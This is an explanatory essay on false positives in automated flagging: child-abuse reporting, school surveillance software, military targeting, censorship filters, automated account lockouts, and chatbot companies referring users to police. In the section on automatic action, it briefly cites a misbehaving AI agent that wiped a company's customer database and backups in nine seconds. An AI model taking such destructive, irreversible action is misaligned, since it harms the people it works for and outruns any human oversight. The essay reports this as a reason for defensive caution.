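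Reviewers can filter out false flags only if their organisation is free to drop them, and the law can make that risky. US companies must report apparent child abuse material on their services to NCMEC. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended this duty to child sex trafficking and to enticement, which includes grooming. It became law on 7 May and gave NCMEC 180 days to issue guidelines on recognising these offences. For a service with at least 100 million monthly users, it raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000, and for later failures from $300,000 to $1 million.

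The Act has no matching penalty for reporting something innocent. If a report costs a company $10 to send, an $850,000 fine makes reporting cheaper than staying silent whenever the chance of a fine exceeds 1 in 85,000. The risk is lower than a cautious lawyer might assume, because the fines apply only to companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report. But a company that reviews carefully spends its own money to spare the police from handling unnecessary reports.

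Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the Act. It considers the trafficking figures a more realistic picture of a crime that companies did not previously have to report, so the additional reports cannot all be useless.

In February 2026, *The Guardian* reported testimony from US child abuse investigators that tips generated by Meta's automated systems were "junk". The following month, NCMEC told the US Senate that it had found problems of consistency and quality in Meta's nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking, many of which police could not pursue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). *The Washington Times* (2026) reported that police closed 28% of Facebook reports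 and 36% of Instagram reports because they contained too little information to open an investigation.

Those percentages are not false positive rates, because a report without a location or a usable account name may concern a real crime that nobody can investigate. Such a report is as useless to a busy police officer as a false positive, but fixing the problem requires more evidence rather than better detection or review.

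Meta's age classifier predicts that some users who claim to be adults are really children, and Meta reported sexual conversations with them. NCMEC complained that Meta had failed to deal with the classifier's false positives. Meta (2026) replied that the police had instead objected that its reports did not explain why it thought the user was a child, so officers could not persuade a judge to authorise a request for records. An officer who sees only a user's stated adult age and a company's assertion that it is false cannot check the flag. Meta has since added profile texts and at least 30 messages of conversation to such reports, and a label for cases where the classifier is the only evidence of age.

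Meta blamed the surge partly on the REPORT Act and partly on NCMEC. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC had agreed on a separate category for reports of sexual conversations without aggravating factors, which NCMEC was to pass on for information only. Meta says a coding error at NCMEC sent these reports directly to investigators until January 2026, and that fixing it cut the number of Meta's reports reaching investigators by about 45%, not counting reports about abuse images. If that is right, much of the overload arose after Meta had sorted the reports correctly. The error doesn't explain the complaints about missing information, and Meta admits that it also sent duplicates and violent images that had nothing to do with children.

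Amazon is the clearest example of what happens when a company reports matches before anyone reviews them. In 2025 it looked for known abuse images in public web data that it planned to use for training AI models, and it reported all 1,098,047 possible matches to NCMEC. Reviewers then confirmed 4,376, so 99.6% were false positives, according to Amazon (2026). The matches came from web pages, so the scan involved no private messages and the reports named no suspects. Google's hash matching also looks for known images, but about 99% of its matches were correct. A much looser similarity threshold would explain the gap, though Amazon has not given a reason.

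Reviewing every image for ten seconds would have taken about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. Amazon could easily have paid for this before it sent any reports. The false reports also distorted public statistics. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's scan.

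Public criticism gave the companies a reason to care about the quality of their reports as well as the number. In August 2026 NCMEC said the eight large companies under investigation had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon withdrew its false reports, and its staff now confirm each match from the web before reporting it.

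### Monitoring schoolchildren

Thousands of US school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press obtained the records of one district, Lawrence in Kansas, for an investigation that The Independent published as *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

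A precision of a little over one-third is far better than in most of the examples above, and four alerts a day is manageable. The Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* reports that Gaggle scans accounts with both AI and human review, so this precision may already reflect some human checking. If a flag led only to a counsellor reading an essay and closing the file, two false alarms for each real concern might be acceptable.

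In Lawrence, some flags had consequences before anyone had checked them properly. Gaggle flagged a photography class's work as possible nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the pictures from the students' school accounts, so staff could not check the flag by looking at them there. Students who had kept copies on their own devices used them to show that the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce such errors.

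In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health examination for someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. The figure does not show how many of those children were in danger, so we cannot tell from it whether the software saved lives or sent children to hospital needlessly. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

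The most serious known case happened in Tennessee in August 2023. Classmates had teased a 13-year-old girl by calling her Mexican, which she was not. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

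Her mother blamed "stupid technology" that picks out words without looking at context. But a member of staff could have read the whole conversation in a minute, and the software did not decide to arrest her daughter. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. Such a law gives staff a strong reason to report a message even if they think it is a joke. The officers and the court could still have treated the message as a joke, but apparently nobody involved did.

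Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended, which is to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police. He said he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment". Lightspeed says its software lets understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive". Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That benefit could well outweigh hundreds of false alarms that take a few minutes each. It does much less to justify an arrest, because a school could have avoided the arrest and still kept the software.

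Outsiders can rarely evaluate these claims because the companies do not disclose their false alert rates, and the public learns them only where a school keeps its own records. The Lawrence school district has since replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods. Nine current and former students are suing the district over the searches. A federal judge dismissed the claims against school officials, partly because the students could not show that questioning them over the photographs was clearly unlawful, according to Bloomberg Law.

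A very quick check can make matters worse by giving a false flag a person's endorsement. In October 2025, a camera system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Staff at the vendor, Omnilert, looked at the image, thought the object closely resembled a gun and forwarded the image "within seconds", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. Police with guns drawn then detained four teenagers. Omnilert said the system, including its human review, had "operated as designed".

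### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Serious allegations about hurried review concern the Israeli army's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. The evidence included communications data, such as whether a person was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changed phones often. Early in the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

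According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. The officers said these included police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants, and people who had been given a militant's old phone. They also said the army changed its threshold when it wanted more targets, and the sample does not measure precision after such a change.

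One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since Hamas's armed wing has no women in its ranks. This check would catch the mistake if Lavender had flagged a woman carrying a militant's old phone, but not if it had wrongly flagged a policeman, a militant's cousin with the same name or any other man as a fighter.

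The officers described pressure to produce targets quickly and a belief that the list had already been checked statistically. Lack of staff does not explain their haste. Reviewing 37,000 names at twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At five minutes each, the work would have taken 385 shifts, which twenty analysts could finish in less than three weeks. A large intelligence service could even have spent an hour on each name over a few months.

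The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal requirements. The army and the six officers disagree about what the scores were for and how carefully people checked them. No outsider has been able to inspect the system or the strike records. The officers' accounts are detailed and largely agree, which makes them hard to dismiss, but the 10% error rate remains a second-hand report of an internal test.

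In March 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had been training a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations in spoken Arabic, so that officers could ask it questions about people under surveillance. In August 2025 the same outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services.

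Stored calls could make review much better. An analyst who doubts a flag could listen to what the person said last month, and a model that handles the dialect well could find the conversation that explains a suspicious phrase. But one source told the reporters that when the army wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the archive. Almost anyone's recorded calls contain something that sounds bad on its own, so a reviewer who searches years of them for evidence to support a flag will probably find some. A reviewer with orders to look for the innocent explanation could use the same archive to clear people.

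## When a flag triggers action without a human decision

Human review takes time, and some operators decide they cannot wait for it. They let the software act on its own flags, so people discover a wrong action only after it has happened.

### From informing to acting alone

Automation is a matter of degree:

| Degree | What the software does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Raises a flag | Decides whether to act, and how | Verus flags a prisoner's call |
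| Recommends | Raises a flag and proposes an action | Approves or rejects the action | Lavender proposes a target, according to the Israeli officers |
| Acts unless vetoed | Starts a countdown to an action | Can cancel it in time | A network tool disconnects a computer after 60 seconds |
| Acts alone | Acts at once | Finds out afterwards, if at all | Gaggle deletes a photograph from a pupil's account |

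If an analyst is asleep or overwhelmed, an action that the software only recommends does not happen, but one that it takes unless vetoed does. Suppose a tool raises 100 flags at once, and the analyst has 60 seconds to cancel the actions and needs 20 seconds to examine each flag. The analyst can check only three, so the other 97 actions go ahead without human review.

Operators give up on prior approval for two reasons, volume and speed. An operator who would need 104,000 reviewers a day will not hire them. Vallas, in *Containing AI agents of chaos*, argues that by the time staff have reviewed an alert, a misbehaving AI agent may already have reached a company's critical systems or backups. He describes an agent that wiped a company's customer database and backups in nine seconds. Vallas works for a security vendor, but nobody could have reviewed an alert in that time. According to TechRadar's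 *AI has crossed a cybersecurity redline*, AI agents can also do a week of an attacker's work in a few hours, which leaves defenders with more alerts and less time for each.

Lisa Einstein, then the chief AI officer of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that AI tools "still need to have a human in the loop", according to FedScoop's *CISA official* (2024). Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* (2026) warns that without human judgement, mistakes can happen at machine speed. Its example is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in 1983 when early-warning computers reported an American missile launch. He correctly judged that the warning was probably false. Petrov had context that the computers lacked and enough time to use it, unlike a reviewer who has 20 seconds and no further information.

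### The decision rule

The earlier comparison between the harm of ignoring a threat and the harm of a wrong action leads to an exact rule. Let p be the probability that a flag is true. C is the cost of a wrong action, and B is the net harm that a right action averts, after subtracting any harm the action itself does. Acting is then better than doing nothing when

pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + B)

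If B is a thousand times C, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An operator who follows the rule should then act even when 999 out of 1,000 actions will be wrong.

In the example of 10 billion messages a day, precision was 0.001%, about 100 times too low to justify acting on every flag. Doing so would avert 99,000C of harm a day (99 × 1,000C) but cause about 10,000,000C. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10 million, it would avert the same amount and cause 1,000C.

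Precision is an average over all flags, so the rule can justify acting on the highest-scoring ones and ignoring the rest. To do this, the operator needs to know the precision at each score. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of a threat only if someone has checked that nine out of ten flags with that score are true.

The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but the operator could also have a person check the flag first. Suppose the check costs K and always gives the right answer, but the delay reduces the benefit of a right action from B to B′. Checking first is better than acting at once when

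K + p(B − B′) < (1 − p)C

The left side is the cost of the check plus the average loss from delay, and the right side is the average cost of the wrong actions that the check prevents. The loss from delay is multiplied by p, so speed matters much less when a flag is probably false. Suppose again that B is 1,000C and that the delay halves it. At a precision of 0.001%, the average loss from delay is 0.005C per flag, so a check is better than immediate action if it costs less than about 0.995C. At a precision of 50%, the average loss is 250C per flag, so immediate action is better. Automatic action therefore makes most sense for fast attacks that the software identifies reliably.

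### Reversible actions and growing costs

C depends on what the operator does. Suppose a successful threat would do 1,000,000 units of harm. Holding a suspicious message for ten minutes does one unit of harm if the message is innocent and prevents 200,000 units if it is not. Closing the sender's account does 1,000 units of harm if the sender is innocent and prevents 900,000 units if not.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Harm averted if right | Required probability |
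|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold the message for ten minutes | 1 | 200,000 | 0.0005% |
| Close the account | 1,000 | 900,000 | 0.11% |

At a precision of 0.001%, the operator should hold every flagged message but close no accounts. Evidence far too weak to justify a severe action can therefore justify a mild one, even though the mild one averts less harm. A mild action can also give the operator time to find out more.

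An automatic action does little harm only if a person or the software actually reverses it. Holding 10 million messages a day is a nuisance if the software releases each one after ten minutes, but it does much more harm if an employee has to release each one by hand, because the backlog may last for weeks.

The simple rule also assumes that every wrong action does the same amount of harm. One blocked phone call is an annoyance, but 100,000 blocked calls in one city could include calls to doctors, and the staff who correct mistakes could not keep up. If an operator wrongly blocks n messages in a day and each wrong block does 1 + n/1,000 units of harm, then 1,000 wrong blocks do two units each, while 10 million do 10,001 units each, or about 100 billion in total.

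If each correct block prevents 200,000 units of harm, the 99 true flags prevent 19.8 million units a day. At one unit of harm per wrong block, the 10 million false positives do 10 million units of harm, so blocking everything flagged looks worthwhile. But if the harm per wrong block grows as wrong blocks accumulate, the same policy does about 5,000 times as much harm as good. An operator who judges each flag as if it were the only one will miss this.

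### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the strongest argument for acting on weak signals. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly useful technologies and some harmful ones, but the urn may contain a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

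Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would fail because a few people would use the bomb even if they were certain to be caught. Governments could not ban the ingredients, which are everywhere, or keep the method secret for long. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use the bomb despite certain capture. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

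The remaining option is to stop people while they prepare. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious scenes to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation, request a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. Police arrest the wearer only in the small fraction of cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings. In this scenario, the officer decides how to respond to a flag, and the first actions are mild.

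Bostrom estimates that, at about $140 per person per year, such a system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output. Reviewing the flagged scenes would be feasible too. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a year, officers would have about 22 million scenes to examine each day. At five minutes per scene, that would take 228,000 officers on duty every day.

He also considers a harsher policy for a world without universal monitoring. The state could jail anyone who, according to "unreliable indicators," had a more than 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He predicts that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but he does not endorse the policy. He mentions barring suspects from the necessary equipment and materials as a milder alternative.

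Bostrom's argument about timing matters more for present policy. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery could spread within days, so a government that waits for clear evidence of the danger may act too late. He suggests that states could in theory build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused, though he admits that a future tyrant could use it.

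He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball and whether surveillance would be desirable overall. He later told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper argues that only very effective preventive policing and better international cooperation would give civilisation general protection against such technologies.

### When the benefit is enormous

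Under the decision rule, a 1% threshold means that preventing the attack is worth 99 times the harm of jailing an innocent person. That is a very low estimate for an attack that would destroy a city. If an attack would kill a million people, and jailing an innocent person is as bad as one death, the threshold falls to about one in a million. In Bostrom's scenario, more than one person in a million is a plotter, so the rule would allow the state to jail anyone at random, without evidence.

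Something is wrong with the rule if it recommends jailing everyone. Part of the answer is that each additional prisoner does more harm to society, which could not survive if everyone were in jail. But this does not settle how many people, between one and 8 billion, the state should jail. Some people would reject the calculation altogether, because they think it is wrong to jail someone known to be almost certainly innocent.

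The probabilities are also guesses. There is no dataset of people who destroyed cities with homemade weapons, so developers could not train a classifier on real cases or check whether one in a hundred people with a score of 1% would have attacked. If the true figure is one in 10,000, a policy that accepts jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter would instead jail about 10,000. Jailing the suspects would also prevent anyone from discovering the mistake, because neither the plotters nor the innocent people would go on to attack.

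*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That would mean fewer plotters, but the risk might not fall much, because even a very small group would be enough if a single attacker could destroy civilisation. Bostrom calculates that halving the number of people who cannot be deterred would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because we do not know whether a new weapon would kill a million people or a billion.

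Surveillance could do enormous harm as well as good. If a permanent monitoring system made a lasting dictatorship even slightly more likely, that harm belongs in C, and the same reasoning that lowered the threshold would raise it again. Bostrom recognises this risk, but replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic, and that its use could require several independent bodies to agree. Neither side has a reliable estimate of these probabilities, so multiplying them by enormous harms gives a result that depends almost entirely on the initial guesses.

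Even if Bostrom is right about the danger, his scenario requires very accurate screening. Suppose software screens 8 billion people, including 8,000 plotters, with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter. To reach his ratio of a hundred innocent people to one plotter, the false positive rate would have to be ten times lower, and the state would still jail about 800,000 innocent people. The software would also miss 80 plotters, each able to destroy a city.

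His argument is strongest for mild and narrow measures. He suggests tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. Threats are more common among these workers than in the whole population, and an innocent scientist who has to answer extra questions loses far less than an innocent person who is imprisoned.

### MonsterMind and forged origins

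In August 2014, former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a secret cyberwarfare programme called MonsterMind to the journalist James Bamford for *Wired*. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would constantly look for traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected foreign attacks. It would block any attack it found and could also retaliate with no human involvement.

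All the public accounts of MonsterMind rest on this one interview. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) and Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* quote or summarise it, so they do not corroborate it. It is unclear whether the programme ever operated, or whether it used machine learning or a fixed list of patterns.

Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital" (Common Dreams, 2014). He also saw a threat to privacy, because the NSA would need access to virtually all private communications entering the country from abroad.

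Forged origins matter much less for blocking attack traffic than for striking back, because blocking requires knowing only that the traffic is harmful, while striking back also requires knowing who sent it. Suppose the software estimates a 95% probability that the traffic is an attack, and that if it is, there is a 50% chance that the apparent sender is the real one. The probability that a counterattack would hit the attacker is then 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5%.

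Blocking and striking back also require different probabilities of being right. If a wrong block does a tenth as much harm as a correct one prevents, blocking requires a probability above 9%, so 95% is ample. If hitting an innocent hospital does ten times as much harm as a successful counterattack does good, striking back requires a probability above 91%, so 47.5% is far too low.

These calculations cover only accidental false positives, but attackers can also cause them on purpose. Anyone who wanted the United States to attack Russian computers could forge traffic from Russia to trigger an automatic American counterattack. The more quickly and predictably the software struck back, the easier this would be. If Russia had a similar system, it could detect the counterattack, which would be real, and retaliate. The KGB's RYaN project, by contrast, sent its warnings to people, who did not have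 to act on them.

### China's blocking of encrypted traffic

China's automatic blocking of encrypted traffic is much better documented, because researchers could test it from outside. For *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) made connections between computers in China and the United States and recorded which ones China's internet censorship system cut off. The blocking, which began in November 2021, targeted tools that people in China use to get past censorship and that encrypt every byte they send. Traffic from these tools looks random from the first byte, unlike ordinary encrypted web traffic, which starts with a recognisable opening message.

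The system used fixed rules and no AI that the researchers could detect. It examined only the first packet of data that a user's computer sent, and let the connection continue if any of these conditions held:

- The average number of 1s among the eight bits of each byte was 3.4 or less, or 4.6 or more. (Random data averages 4.)
- The first six bytes were printable characters, such as English letters and digits.
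- More than half of the bytes were printable.
- The packet contained more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
- It began like one of two common web protocols, TLS or HTTP.

The firewall could block any remaining connection. It used a form of anomaly detection, flagging connections that did not look like ordinary traffic without establishing that they came from a tool for evading censorship. Once it had flagged a connection, it dropped everything the user's computer sent to the same port on that server for up to three minutes. An older part of the firewall sends messages to a suspicious server to confirm what it is, but the new system blocked the connection without them in more than 99% of tests.

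Wu and colleagues estimated the false positives by applying the rules to copies of traffic at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules would have blocked 9.7 million of 1.7 billion connections, or roughly 0.6%, over about three months in 2022. That is more than one a second on a single campus, too many for a person to approve individually.

The researchers expected few people on an American campus to need such tools, so they counted nearly all these connections as false positives. The data supported this assumption. Truly random connections would rarely begin with the same six bytes, but one six-byte opening occurred 479,000 times, so it probably came from an ordinary program. The researchers also sent the real firewall 442,928 openings from connections that their version of the rules would have blocked. The firewall blocked all but one, which revealed a further exemption, so their version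 was close to the real one.

The 0.6% figure may not hold for traffic from China. The firewall made no exception for the Chinese characters the researchers tested, so it could block a program whose messages began with Chinese text when it would allow one whose messages began with English.

If one connection in 10,000 came from a tool for evading censorship and the rules caught every one of these, there would be about 60 false positives for each true positive, a precision of 1.6%. The censor limited the damage by applying the rules only to certain ranges of internet addresses, mainly at data centres where people rent servers. This left 98% of the 5.5 million addresses in the researchers' scan unaffected. Within those ranges, the censor also blocked only about 26% of the connections that the rules flagged.

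Restricting the addresses probably raised precision, because censorship tools often run on rented servers. If one connection in 100 to these addresses came from such a tool, the same rules would have a precision of about 63%. Blocking a random quarter of flagged connections does not change precision, because it spares true and false positives in equal proportion, but it reduces the false positive rate from 0.6% to about 0.16% and gives the firewall less to process.

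Blocking only a fraction of flagged connections still lets the censor catch most people who use circumvention tools, because they connect repeatedly. If each connection has a 26.3% chance of being blocked, the chance of making ten in a row without a block is 0.737 to the power of 10, or about 5%. Someone whose ordinary traffic looks random only once will usually get through, but a program that always starts with an unusual packet will be blocked as often as a circumvention tool.

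Even a censor that wanted to block these tools considered the harm from false positives. It probably ignored the harm to people it correctly blocked from reading or saying what the government forbids, which a more precise system would increase.

According to Wu and colleagues, the firewall was still blocking random-looking traffic on 7 March 2023 but had stopped by 15 March. The reason is unknown. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025) reports measurements of a much broader interruption. For about 74 minutes that day, the firewall disrupted every connection between China and the rest of the world on port 443, which most encrypted websites use. This does not count as a false alarm because its cause is unknown, but it shows how much an automatic system can cut off at once.

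### The flights cancelled in December 2003

On 21 December 2003 the US government raised its terrorism alert level from yellow to orange, and almost 30 international flights were later cancelled. In *Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003*, Myers and Roston (2005) reported for NBC News that the key evidence for the alert was a mistaken CIA analysis. CIA technicians thought they had found secret al-Qaeda messages in the moving headlines at the bottom of Al Jazeera's broadcasts. The supposed messages gave dates, flight numbers and the coordinates of targets, including the White House and the small town of Tappahannock, Virginia.

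Tom Ridge, then Secretary of Homeland Security, confirmed to NBC that there had been no secret messages. French police had meanwhile detained and questioned seven men in Paris, according to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Raised Terror Level Because of CIA Errors* (2005).

Later reporting traced the codes to Dennis Montgomery, a contractor who said his software could find them. In Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009), the journalist Aram Roston described them as hidden numbers in the form of bar codes. Daub (2014), in *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA*, summarises the account in James Risen's book *Pay Any Price*, in which French officials demanded the software and their engineers concluded that it was a hoax because the broadcast images had too few pixels to contain the messages.

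Montgomery disputes this and sued Risen for defamation. A federal judge dismissed the case because Montgomery never produced the software, which left only his word that it worked, according to Courthouse News' *Risen Cleared on Labeling CIA Contractor a 'Con Artist'*. These accounts don't show that the software used AI, or even that it did what he said. Ridge confirmed the false alarm, so the evidence for it does not depend on Risen's account.

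People, not software, made every decision in this case, but it shows that human approval gives little protection when nobody can test the flag. The CIA kept the analysis so secret that few people could challenge it, though some senior agency officials thought the theory implausible. Ridge also had doubts, but said that other intelligence and a recent attack in Saudi Arabia meant the government could not dismiss the messages. He still thought cancelling the flights had been right.

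The decision rule gives Ridge's defence some support. If a hijacking would do 10,000 times as much harm as cancelling a flight, cancelling is justified when the probability of a hijacking is above 0.01%. An official could doubt the evidence and still think it met that threshold. But officials had no basis for putting the probability at 0.01% rather than at practically zero. They could have asked independent engineers to examine the images, or run the software on a cookery programme to see whether it found flight numbers there too.

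Risen also reported that the White House discussed shooting down airliners based on this intelligence. Suppose a plane carries 250 people and would kill 2,500 more on the ground if terrorists had seized it. Those on board would die in the crash anyway, so shooting it down would save 2,500 lives if the warning was true and kill 250 people if it was false. It would save lives on average only if the probability that the warning was true exceeded 250/2,750, or about 9%. That threshold is roughly 900 times higher than the one for cancelling the flight. Bamford compared this evidence to tea leaves and told NBC that officials have to judge intelligence against the action they plan to take.

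### Automated defence since 2025

In April 2025, an automatic Microsoft defence acted on false alarms and locked people in many organisations out of their work accounts. Administrators blamed a new tool called MACE Credential Revocation. The tool flags users as high risk if their passwords have appeared in places such as the dark web, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reported that many administrators suspected false positives because the affected accounts had passwords that were not used anywhere else.

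Microsoft attributed the alerts to its own error in logging tokens, the digital passes that keep users signed in. The sources do not describe the tool as AI, but even a perfect classifier would not have helped if the data it received were wrong. This one error also left administrators in many organisations dealing with false positives at the same time.

The harm to each user was modest. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a lockout in which the writer lost part of a Saturday morning, suspected a false positive and changed the password anyway. The account also had strong multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, so a thief with only the password probably could not have signed in. This lowers B and raises the probability needed to justify a lockout. For such an account, Microsoft could have asked for a new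 password at the next sign-in instead.

The outages of November 2026 are not further examples. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed its outage on a network upgrade and JPMorgan Chase blamed its own on a software bug. The NSA's internal communications failed while the agency was installing patches for a vulnerability that researchers had found with AI. The patching did harm, but it was a defensive response to a real vulnerability.

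One clear case in two years does not show that such errors are rare, because a company that wrongly blocks a connection has little reason to announce it, and the person on the other end may think the network is down.

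## Chatbot companies and AI agents that report users

Companies that run chatbots close millions of accounts, but OpenAI and Anthropic have staff read a conversation before reporting the user to the police. The people these companies screen use ChatGPT or Claude to draft crime novels, vent their anger and ask about the news, and a few use them to plan violence.

### How a conversation reaches the police

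OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Software scans users' writing and behaviour with classifiers, language models, hash matching and blocklists. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation.

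OpenAI notifies the police if a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.

OpenAI has widened its standard for reporting users to the police. In 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" a user to them over an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism). The 2026 version commits OpenAI to making the referral and no longer requires the harm to be serious or physical.

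Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives itself broader discretion to disclose user data. Its September 2026 privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. The harm need not be imminent, and damage to a building could be enough. However, the policy only limits when Anthropic may disclose data, and its reviewers may follow a stricter rule.

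Anthropic applies a stricter test when the police approach it. It requires a warrant, subpoena or other valid legal process, unless it believes an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death. OpenAI (2026) has a similar exception for government requests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the company reported to the authorities | More than 200, July to September 2026 | No figure in its transparency report |
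| Emergency requests from the authorities, July to December 2025 | 10 (data disclosed in 1) | 0 |
| Child abuse reports to NCMEC, January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 15,079 |

The data on emergency requests come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the data on child abuse reports come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). OpenAI announced the 200 referrals in October 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not give the number of arrests, the countries involved or the number of users screened.

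On a service with a billion users, 200 referrals in a quarter would be one for every five million users. Even if the software flagged only one user in 100,000 in that quarter, reviewers would be discarding 49 of every 50 flags. They probably remove most of the false positives, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 200 people were dangerous.

Anthropic publishes more about its bans. In the first half of 2026, it closed 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of those appealed. In the previous half-year, it reversed 1,700 out of 52,000, or 3.3%, according to its earlier figures. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude is not available, so neither percentage is an error rate for threats. The rise suggests that Anthropic either made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them.

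### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia spent several days describing scenes of gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged managers to alert the Canadian authorities. The managers decided not to, because OpenAI had found no "credible or imminent planning", which its standard then required for alerting the police. OpenAI banned the account.

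On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The victims were the user's mother and stepbrother, a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 or 13, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The user then committed suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the shooting.

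The software flagged the right person eight months before the attack, but the decision about the flag was a failure. It is hard to say how bad that decision was at the time, because OpenAI has not released the conversation or disclosed how many other people wrote similar things that summer and harmed nobody. If there were five, the managers made a terrible mistake, but if there were 50,000, a rule that caught this attacker would also have sent the police to tens of thousands of innocent people.

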